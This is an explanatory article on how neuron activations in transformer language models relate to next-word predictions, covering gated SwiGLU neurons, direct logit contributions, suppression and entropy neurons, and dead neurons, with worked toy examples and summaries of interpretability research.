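# Neuron activations in language models and what they show about the next word

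## What an activation is and how a text produces one

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It contains a very large number of neurons. Each neuron is a short formula that combines numbers describing the text so far and returns a single number, the neuron's activation. This vocabulary comes from the study of nerve cells, as does the habit of saying that a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. The word "fires" is figurative here, since an activation can fall anywhere in a continuous range, which in most current models includes negative values.

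Anyone with a copy of a model can record every activation for any text, exactly and with little computation. Interpreting the activations is harder. People most often assume that a neuron with a large activation, positive or negative, helped produce the model's prediction, and that a neuron with an activation near zero did not. Under that assumption, someone who wants to know why a model predicted "Paris" would sort the neurons by the size of their activations, study the largest and ignore the rest.

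Versions of this reading appear both in explanations for newcomers and in working methods. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, an article about image-recognition networks, describes a neuron with a positive activation as "excited" by its input. *GLASS* (2025), a method for running a language model with only some of its neurons, scores each neuron by the average size of its activation over a collection of texts. It also offers an alternative score, which estimates how much the model's error would change if the neuron were removed. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) cautions that size alone measures how strongly a neuron responds, not how much it influences later computation. Its score multiplies the size of the activation by the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the model's running state.

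Calling a neuron "responsible" is a claim about causes. The usual test is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many texts, and running the rest of the model as before to see what changes.

### From a text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the transformer in terms that much later work on neurons has adopted. An example from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes these terms easier to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which can be followed by a verb like "does" but not "do". If "athlete" becomes "athletes", the correct verb becomes "do". The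 verb depends on a noun four words before the end of the opening, even though the plural noun "managers" is closer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the six words here is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table it learned during training. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model's designers choose the length of these vectors. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

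The looked-up vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total: every layer takes its input from the total and adds its result back in. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect of one layer as a plain sum:

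new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Since layers only ever add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the total unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Attention comes first in the layer, and it is the only part that moves information from one position to another. An attention head computes a vector from the residual stream at each position, averages those vectors using weights that depend on the text, and adds a transformed version of the average to the position it is updating. The vector at "like" starts with no information about the athlete, but it can contain some after a head gives weight to the second position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) states that a head at one position draws on that position and earlier ones, not later ones. So only the last position has access to the whole text, and the model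 predicts the next token from there.

The neurons are in the MLP, which processes each position separately with the same parameters. Before the MLP runs, the model normalizes the vector. In the Llama models, this means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then rescaling each coordinate by a learned factor. If every number in the vector doubled, the neurons would still receive practically the same input. Each neuron computes its activation from one or two weighted sums of the normalized coordinates. It then multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. At "like", a neuron receives only the vector at that position, but its activation can still depend on "athlete", because attention in the same layer or an earlier one may have carried that information over.

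After the last layer the model normalizes the final vector once more and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size and either sign. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

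If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3 for "does", 1 for "do" and 0 for "is", the exponentials would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, giving probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same result. The model, or the program that runs it, then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the new position.

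### What training fixes and what the text changes

The table of token vectors, the weights in attention, the input and output weights of every neuron and the unembedding are parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. The residual vectors, the attention weights, the activations and the logits exist only while the model is processing a text. Chris Olah, who worked with Elhage on the 2021 paper, compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. In this comparison, a neuron is a variable that is always part of the program but whose value depends on what the program is doing.

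Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers has 16,384 neurons in each layer, or 524,288 altogether. Each neuron has a separate activation at each position, so the six tokens about the athlete produce more than three million activations. Arora and colleagues accordingly treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate items when they trace what led to a prediction. A remark such as "neuron 512 in layer 10 is high" is incomplete without a text and a position in that text.

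A neuron's output weights form a vector that is the same for every text. The neuron can only add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream, and the activation is that multiple.

### Plain neurons and gated neurons

In the original transformer a neuron has one set of input weights, w, and usually a constant b, the bias. With x for the normalized residual vector and a dot for the weighted sum of its coordinates, the neuron computes

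pre-activation: z = w · x + b

activation: a = f(z)

and adds a × o to the residual stream, where o stands for its output weights. The function f is the activation function. Some bend in f is necessary, since without one the whole MLP would reduce to a single matrix multiplication and the individual neurons would have no significance of their own. The bend is also the reason that researchers look for meaning in neurons more than in the coordinates of the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior at all. The neurons do not allow this, because f acts on each of them separately.

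Most recent open models use a gated neuron instead, which has two sets of input weights, g for the gate and p for a plain weighted sum:

gate pre-activation: z = g · x

plain sum: u = p · x

activation: a = f(z) × u

The bias is gone, as in many current models. Code and papers, including *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), often call the three matrices that hold these weights for a whole layer the gate projection, the up projection and the down projection. The up projection holds the plain weights, and the down projection the output weights.

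The gated design spread because it improved predictions. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained otherwise matched transformers to fill in missing stretches of text and compared their log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on text held back from training. Gated neurons need three matrices where plain ones need two, so Shazeer gave the gated models a third fewer neurons per layer (2,048 against 3,072) to keep the number of parameters equal. Plain neurons scored 1.677 with the simplest activation function, ReLU, and slightly worse with two smoother ones, GELU (1.679) and Swish (1.683). Gated neurons with the same three functions scored 1.645, 1.633 and 1.636, in the same order. A version that multiplied two weighted sums with no activation function scored 1.648, better than every plain model, so most of the gain seems to have come from the multiplication rather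 than the choice of activation function. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement.

SwiGLU, the gated neuron with Swish as its f, has since become a standard component. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines twelve open models. Ten use SwiGLU, and the other two, from Google's Gemma family, use GeGLU, which uses GELU instead of Swish.

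### The values each function allows

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes the activation functions ReLU, GELU and SiLU (the standard form of Swish) as the input times a multiplier between 0 and 1 that never falls as the input rises. ReLU's multiplier is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns everything else into zero.

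GELU replaces the jump with a gradual rise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, began with a rule that keeps the input z with probability Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and otherwise replaces it with zero. GELU is the average outcome of that rule, z × Φ(z). SiLU uses the logistic function as its multiplier, which gives z / (1 + exp(−z)). Hendrycks and Gimpel mentioned SiLU in passing and found it somewhat worse than GELU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU for programs that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. Later that year, *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) named it Swish and included an adjustable constant, which language models normally set to 1.

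| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.03 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 |

For large positive inputs, ReLU, GELU and SiLU give nearly the same output. For negative inputs, ReLU outputs zero, while GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 at an input near −0.75, and SiLU, as Elfwing and colleagues calculated, falls to about −0.28 at an input near −1.28. Both smooth functions then rise back toward zero as the input becomes more negative, because the multiplier shrinks faster than the input grows in magnitude. *Searching for Activation Functions* reports that a large share of pre-activations fell between −5 and 0, the range that contains these dips.

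An activation near zero can come from very different pre-activations. In a plain SiLU neuron, pre-activations of −5 and about −0.07 both give −0.033, though only the second is close to the point where the neuron would turn strongly positive. ReLU discards even more information, because it turns both −0.01 and −50 into exactly zero.

These floors apply to f, so they limit the activation of a plain neuron but not that of a gated one, where f's output is multiplied by the plain sum u, which can be any size and either sign. Gerstner and Schütze work through the combinations. When the gate pre-activation is strongly positive, the activation takes the sign of the plain sum and can be large in either direction. When the gate pre-activation is slightly negative, f returns a small negative number, so the activation has the opposite sign to the plain sum. Even then, the activation need not be small.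 With f at its lowest value of −0.28 and a plain sum of 10, it is −2.8.

### Which number papers call the activation

The word "activation" can refer to either of two quantities in a plain neuron and to at least three in a gated neuron. Older descriptions of threshold neurons use it for the weighted sum, before any function is applied. Elfwing and colleagues use it for the output of SiLU. That is the natural choice for a plain neuron, but in a gated neuron it would mean the gate value f(z), without the multiplication by u. Gerstner and Schütze mean the final product. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving each quantity its own name: gate preactivation, gate output, value-branch output and product. Many authors also speak of the "activations" of the residual stream, which are not the values of neurons.

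Neurons in a SwiGLU model can be strongly negative even though a histogram of their gate values stops at −0.28, so a reader who confuses these quantities can badly misread the histogram. The choice of quantity also affects research results. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of items that could account for a model's choice of verb. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they used the values just before the down projection than when they used the vectors that the same MLPs produce after it.

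From here on, "activation" means the value just before the down projection, which multiplies the neuron's output weights. It is f(z) in a plain neuron and f(z) × u in a gated one. "Pre-activation" means a weighted sum before f is applied, and "gate value" means f(z) in a gated neuron.

### Three neurons and two texts

A toy example that ignores normalization can show all of these numbers. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a text produces the vector x = (2, 1) at its last position. The MLP has three gated neurons that use the SiLU activation function. Neuron A has gate weights (1.5, 1) and plain weights (0, 1). Neuron B has the same gate weights but plain weights (−1, 1). Neuron C has gate weights (−2, −1) and the same plain weights as A.

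For neuron A the gate pre-activation is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. SiLU multiplies this by 0.982 and returns 3.93. The plain sum is 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the activation is 3.93 × 1 = 3.93. The calculation is the same for the other neurons and for a second text, which produces x = (−2, 1).

| Residual vector | Neuron | Gate pre-activation | Gate value | Plain sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
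| (2, 1) | A | 4 | 3.93 | 1 | 3.93 |
| (2, 1) | B | 4 | 3.93 | −1 | −3.93 |
| (2, 1) | C | −5 | −0.03 | 1 | −0.03 |
| (−2, 1) | A | −2 | −0.24 | 1 | −0.24 |
| (−2, 1) | B | −2 | −0.24 | 3 | −0.72 |
| (−2, 1) | C | 3 | 2.86 | 1 | 2.86 |

On the first text, A and B would be the responsible neurons under the common reading, and C would be idle. On the second, C would be responsible and B much less so, even though the parameters are the same for both texts.

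Papers that define "activation" differently might report neuron B's value on the first text as 4, 3.93 or −3.93, all describing the same neuron at the same moment. Its value on the second text, −0.72, is well below −0.28, the minimum for a plain SiLU neuron, because the plain sum tripled a small negative gate value.

The minus sign on B's activation is partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the plain weights and the output weights of a gated neuron leaves its behavior unchanged. If B had plain weights of (1, −1) and its output weights were reversed, its activation on the first text would be +3.93, but it would add the same vector to the residual stream. The same is not true of a plain neuron with ReLU, GELU or SiLU, because f treats positive and negative inputs differently.

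Neuron C has a plain sum of 1 on both texts. Its gate pre-activation rose from −5 to 3, and that change alone moved its activation from the smallest of the three to the largest.

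## The arithmetic from a neuron's value to the next word

A neuron's activation scales the output weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Whether this makes a word such as "Paris" more or less likely depends on those weights and on the few steps that turn the residual stream into probabilities. For one part of the neuron's influence, these steps reduce to a single product for each candidate word.

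### The direct contribution

The final vector at the last position is a long sum. It contains the starting vector of the last token, the outputs of the attention heads at that position and, for each neuron there, the activation times the output weights, a × o. Let s be the number that the final normalization divides this sum by, and let v be the unembedding row of a candidate token, with the learned rescaling of the coordinates already multiplied in. The token's logit is the dot product of v with the final vector, divided by s. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, each neuron supplies a term of its own:

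direct contribution = a × (o · v) / s

Training fixes o · v, which has one value for each pair of neuron and token. Only a and s change with the text.

The value of s complicates the calculation because it depends on the length of the whole final vector, so every neuron has some influence on it. The usual solution is to hold s at the value it had on the actual text, which makes the logits respond linearly to any change in the final vector. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) does this, and also subtracts from each logit the average over the whole vocabulary, since only differences between logits matter.

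In this formula, an activation of 1 with a dot product of 5 has the same effect on a token's logit as an activation of 5 with a dot product of 1. A negative activation lowers the logits of tokens with positive dot products and raises those of tokens with negative ones. An activation near zero adds almost nothing unless the dot product is unusually large. A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, however high its activation.

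Only neurons at the last position contribute directly to the next-word prediction. In "The athlete that the managers like", a neuron active at "athlete" may well help the model predict "does", but its output can reach the last position only through attention, so its direct contribution is zero.

### Three candidate words

On the first text of the toy example, neurons A, B and C had activations of 3.93, −3.93 and −0.03. A new neuron, D, has an activation of 6. Suppose the model is choosing between "apple", "pear" and "stone", and the rest of the model gives each word a logit of 1. The example leaves out normalization for now. The pushes below are in the order apple, pear, stone.

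| Neuron | Activation | Push per unit of activation | Direct contribution | Probability of "apple" without the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.93 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (1.96, 0, 0) | 49% |
| B | −3.93 | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, −1.96, 0) | 79% |
| C | −0.03 | (0.5, 0.5, 3) | (−0.02, −0.02, −0.10) | 86% |
| D | 6 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (3, 3, 3) | 87% |

With all four neurons in place, the logits are 5.95 for "apple", 3.90 for "stone" and 2.02 for "pear", which give probabilities of about 87%, 11% and 2%. Sorting the neurons by activation would put D first, even though D has no effect on these probabilities.

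Neurons A and B have activations of equal size, and each shifts one logit by 1.96, but removing A lowers the probability of "apple" by 38 percentage points, while removing B lowers it by only 8. B's activation is negative, but it still raises the probability of "apple" because it lowers the logit of "pear", a competing word. The effect is smaller because "pear" would be a weak competitor even without B.

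C lowers the logit of "apple" slightly but lowers that of "stone" by more, so "apple" gains from it. The sign of a neuron's direct contribution to a word therefore does not determine whether the neuron makes that word more likely, because its effect on the alternatives also matters. For this reason, researchers often work with the difference between two logits. The neurons responsible for "apple" then depend on which word it is compared with. A contributes 1.96 to its lead over "stone" and B contributes nothing, while A and B each contribute 1.96 to its lead over "pear".

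C has a small effect on this text because its activation is low, even though its weights give it the strongest effect per unit of activation of the four neurons. On the second text, where its activation was 2.86, C adds 8.57 to the logit of "stone", and "stone" gets a probability of 99.9% whatever D's activation is.

### Output weights as lists of words

Anyone with a model's parameters can compute o · v for every token and rank the vocabulary by how strongly a neuron favors each one, without running the model on any text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used such rankings in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* to argue that an MLP works like a memory. On their account, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain texts, its output weights are the value stored under that key, and the MLP returns the sum of all its values, each multiplied by its neuron's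 activation. They studied a 16-layer model with 65,536 ReLU neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. ReLU activations are never negative, so a neuron's ranking of the vocabulary stays the same on every text that activates it.

If the account is right, a neuron's output weights should promote words that tend to follow the texts that activate it. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues found the training text with the highest activation and compared its next word with the word the neuron's output weights promoted most. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the rate of agreement climbed, to as much as 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the connection is real, but the words still differed for the great majority of upper-layer neurons, even at their strongest activation. Agreement was far higher for some individual neurons. The top word for one neuron in layer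 15 was "part", which came next in 92% of the fifty texts that activated the neuron most, in phrases such as "owing in large part".

The poor agreement in lower layers may reflect the method more than the neurons. Reading a layer 3 neuron with the unembedding requires assuming that layer 3 uses the directions of the residual stream the same way the end of the model does, and the paper calls this assumption naive.

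Even in the upper layers, single neurons rarely decided a layer's output. In every layer, the top word of the MLP's summed output differed from every individual neuron's top word on at least 68% of 4,000 test texts. For example, if one neuron adds (3, 2, 0) to the scores of "apple", "pear" and "stone" and another adds (0, 2, 3), the total is (3, 4, 3), so "pear" has the highest total although it is neither neuron's top word. When a layer's top word did match a neuron's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

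In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split a neuron's effect on a word into the two factors used above, a static score (o · v) and a dynamic coefficient (the activation). Graduate students looked for themes in the thirty top-scoring tokens of 280 neurons, some from the Wikipedia model and some from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). One GPT-2 neuron favored "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another favored "which", "whose" and "whom". The students could assign 55% of the tokens to a theme in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors with similar statistics the figures were 23% and 16%, so a fair amount of the apparent meaning comes from the reader rather than the neuron.

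The same paper tested whether MLPs build a prediction by raising the right word's score or by lowering the scores of the wrong ones. In each layer of a larger GPT-2, it took the ten neurons with the largest product of activation size and output-weight length. When a word was rising to first place and would stay there, these neurons gave it scores between −4.9 and 8.5, with a mean of 1.3. A word that was losing first place got scores between −3.6 and 4.0, with a mean of 0.1. Words seemed to lose first place because the scores of other words rose, not because neurons lowered theirs. In the last layers, however, some of the dominant neurons strongly lowered the leading word's score.

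### The neuron for " an"

English puts "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, but a model that predicts one token at a time has to choose the article before it produces the noun. GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, contains a neuron that is important to this choice. The search for it began with a short text about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" (the space is part of the token) a 64% probability of coming next. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it preferred " a".

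Activation patching located the difference. This method runs the model on the lemon text, replaces one component's output with its output from the apple text, and measures how much of the lead of " an" over " a" returns. The MLP of layer 31 restored 49% of the lead. Neuron 892 in that layer restored 50% alone, so the rest of the layer together added nothing.

The neuron's output weights explain the effect. Their dot product with the vector for " an", which the discoverers called the neuron's congruence with the token, is far higher than their dot products with the vectors for ordinary words such as " any" or " had". The few other outliers are mostly variants such as "An" and "an". GPT-2 uses the same vectors to look up input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the active neuron roughly adds the vector for " an" to the residual stream. The unembedding then turns this into a higher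 logit for " an".

Over about ten million tokens of varied text, " an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations it always was. This is close to an ideal case for the common reading of activations. The relation is still somewhat noisy. One likely reason is that several other neurons also have fairly high congruence with " an" and could produce the prediction without this one.

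Neuron 1921 in layer 28 looked like a similar neuron for " though", but its activation tracked the prediction of " though" much less well. Its output weights favor " however" almost as strongly, so its activation was also high whenever the model predicted " however" instead. A search for neurons and tokens that matched each other and little else found five pairs in which activation did track the prediction, but these were the best of all the pairs in the model.

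Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, call such units next-token neurons. For each token in GPT-2 Large's vocabulary, they found the neuron with the highest congruence, and most of these neurons were in the late layers. They also applied the same arithmetic one step earlier, taking the dot product of an attention head's output with a neuron's input weights to measure how far the head pushes the neuron's activation up. For a neuron that predicts "as", one head gave a strong push in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". A neuron for "number" had one head for rankings ("peaked at number one") and another for identification ("passport number"), so the same high activation can arise for different reasons. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, but these descriptions predicted the heads'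 activity on new texts only modestly, scoring about 0.58 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5.

### Neurons that push words down

A high activation can also make the words a neuron is about less likely. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed o · v for every neuron and token in five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, then examined how each neuron's values were distributed over the vocabulary. Most tokens usually have values near zero, and the interesting neurons have a long tail. They call a neuron with a positive tail a prediction neuron. It raises a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050 that usually stand for years. Suppression neurons have a negative tail, and one example lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. They also found partition neurons, which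 raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. One of these separates tokens that begin with a space from tokens that do not.

Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the model onward, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern appeared in all five copies and was largely the same in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It qualifies the earlier conclusion that MLPs work by promotion, since late layers evidently use suppression too.

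Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so a high activation is not always support for the token that follows. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is often high just before a year. Judged by its activations alone, it would seem to predict years, but its output weights make them less likely. Their explanation is that such neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine into a better estimate than any single neuron could give.

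All of these models have plain GELU neurons, whose activations are never much below zero, so the sign of the output weights almost always determines whether a neuron raises or lowers a word's score. This doesn't hold for gated neurons, whose activations can have either sign. Because of a sign symmetry noted by Gerstner and Schütze, the same gated neuron could look like a prediction neuron in one version of the parameters and a suppression neuron in another. To tell which words it favors on a given text, you need the sign of its activation on that text.

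Gerstner and Schütze compare a neuron's output weights with its input weights instead of with the vocabulary. Some neurons add more of a direction they detect, some remove it, and some write in a direction unrelated to any they detect. This comparison works in early layers too, where translating a neuron into words is least reliable.

### Neurons with mixed word lists

For many neurons, the list of strongest tokens has no clear meaning. In layer 13 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, one neuron's strongest tokens are "coming" in several spellings, with dot products of up to 0.31, but another's are fragments such as "hazi", "unders" and "Lak", none above 0.08. A neuron like the second might have no direct effect on the next word, or its output weights might combine several groups of words that are hard to tell apart in the list.

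Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested the idea of a mixture with ROTATE, a method that needs no text. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a vector affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. Among neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts, the median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one 7-billion-parameter model and at the 95th in another. ROTATE turns a neuron's weight vector toward a nearby direction with higher kurtosis and records that direction as a "vocabulary channel". It then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, fifty times for each vector.

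To check the channels in a neuron's output weights, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the weights into a model as if they were a word to repeat, and collected the tokens the model produced. After they removed one channel, that channel's tokens became about 87% to 90% less frequent. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. This is good evidence that a neuron's output weights can hold separable groups of words. The test did not measure how much each group matters on ordinary text, where the neuron's output is one small term among many.

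A mixed list also limits what a single activation can show. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that an active neuron promotes all its output channels together, since the activation multiplies the entire vector. A neuron whose output weights favored both fruit and legal terms would raise the logits of fruit names even in a contract. This would not harm the prediction as long as other neurons, or the rest of the residual stream, kept those logits low.

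Despite such mixtures, researchers have again become interested in reading neurons directly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returned to the sum of activations times output weights and compared it with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's internal vectors as a few active features. Many researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret.

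### Neurons that act through normalization

The formula for the direct contribution holds s fixed, but some neurons have most of their effect by changing s. Gurnee and colleagues found one, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, while studying neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalizes large weights, so they expected such neurons to be useful enough to offset the penalty. This neuron had the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its effect varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Because it is in the last layer, it also cannot act through later layers.

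When Gurnee and colleagues held the neuron's activation at higher and higher values, s rose sharply. Dividing by a larger s brings all the logits closer together, so the probabilities spread out over more tokens while the tokens' ranking stays nearly the same. Entropy measures this spread, so they named the unit an entropy neuron.

Neuron D behaves this way once normalization is back in the example. Suppose the example's logits already include division by s, and the final vector would be half as long without D. Removing D would then double the gap between every pair of logits, raising "apple" from 87% to 98%. D therefore lowers the model's confidence, even though it adds the same amount to each word's logit and so has no effective direct contribution.

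Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through s. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in the model's error, once letting s change and once holding it at its original value. For randomly chosen last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons they differed greatly, and for some of these the effect with s held fixed was only a small fraction of the total.

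A long vector can have little direct effect on the logits because the unembedding barely responds to some directions. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 768 directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, and found that the response drops almost to zero near the 755th. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these last dozen or so directions, where a vector adds to the length of the residual stream but barely changes any logit directly. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. Normalization accounted for around 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 and Phi-2, but only around 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

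Repeated text is a good example of how the model uses these neurons. The second time a passage appears, the model can copy it and becomes very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small from rising above its usual level during the repeat, entropy fell by up to 70%. Across ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions and prevented large errors on confident predictions that were wrong. It works as a hedge, and its activation has little to do with which word the model ranks first.

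Later work has confirmed the mechanism but complicated its description. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% while changing the prediction error by only 0.1%. As expected, the neurons lost this function in versions of the model retrained to work without normalization. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that the entropy neurons of Llama 3 8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights are not essential. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and versions given further training to act as assistants differ in confidence but have largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons cannot explain the difference. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* argues that directions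 at the bottom of the ranking matter more than their size implies, so the "null" directions may not be quite as empty as the name suggests.

Stolfo and colleagues also described token-frequency neurons, which shift every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. These neurons do contribute directly to the logits, but the effect is spread across the entire vocabulary, so a list of the top twenty words would summarize it poorly. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the prediction toward the overall frequencies of words by lowering common words and raising rare ones. The researchers had expected the reverse. Their explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common words even more often than they occur.

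### Influence that passes through later layers

For neurons below the last layer, the direct contribution leaves out everything that later attention heads and MLPs do with the neuron's output. In the simplest case, the output weights of a neuron in layer 10 line up with the input weights of one in layer 20. The early neuron can then raise the later one's activation, and the later one can raise the score of a word that the early neuron's own output weights do not favor.

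Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that switch attention heads off. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens available to it, and many heads place nearly all of it on the first token when they have nothing useful to do. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, what the head copies from that token is about 19 times smaller than what it copies from others, so a head that attends only to the first token adds very little. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 pushes one head in layer 5 toward this state. When they deleted the neuron's positive activations from that head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. A high value of this neuron can therefore influence the next word by keeping other information out of the residual stream, and a list of words made from its output weights would not show this effect.

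Later layers can also undo a direct contribution. An early neuron's output weights may add 2 to the logit of "pear", and a later neuron may respond to the same vector by subtracting most of that amount. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) lists the sixteen tokens that each neuron it studies pushes up most and the sixteen it pushes down most. Because later layers can cancel these effects, it also compares the lists with the effect of removing the neuron. Gradients give an approximation that takes less compute, replacing the fixed dot product o · v with one that accounts for how the later layers behave on the given text.

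## How often neurons are high, negative or near zero

An activation of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing the neuron's values on other texts. If the neuron is usually at 0, something in this text raised it, but if it is always close to 4, we can learn almost nothing about the text from the value. Researchers therefore run a model over millions of tokens and record every neuron's activations. The recordings are simplest for models with ReLU neurons, where each activation is either positive, meaning the neuron is on, or exactly zero, meaning it is off.

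### Neurons that never turn on

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded neuron activations in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as on if its activation was above zero, however far above. Their texts included Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, mathematics problems and computer code. They loaded one layer at a time, so even the largest model needed only one graphics processor.

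Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero over more than 20 million tokens. They call such neurons dead. Dead neurons appeared only in the first half of each model, and larger models had more of them. The other neurons also turned on less often in larger models.

Their explanation is that early layers mostly deal with shallow patterns, such as particular words. These patterns are few enough that many can have their own neuron in a large model. Later layers deal with meanings that far outnumber the neurons, so few meanings can have their own. The recordings fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

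A dead neuron may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample, since OPT's training data was thousands of times larger. But on the recorded texts, removing the neuron would leave every prediction unchanged, because an activation of exactly zero adds nothing to the residual stream.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons, and its neurons were much less selective than those in the other OPT models. Unlike those models, it normalizes the vector after each attention and MLP step instead of before. Voita and colleagues suspect that this choice explains the difference.

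### Detectors of words and positions

Some early neurons respond to a single word. To count as a token detector in the study, a neuron had to be on at least 95% of the times one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of the times it was on. The preceding words therefore made almost no difference to whether it was on. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Each usually covered a few variants of one word, such as its capitalized form. No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered more than 10,000, because each layer mostly added tokens that the layers below did not cover. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for neurons that respond to sequences of two or three tokens.

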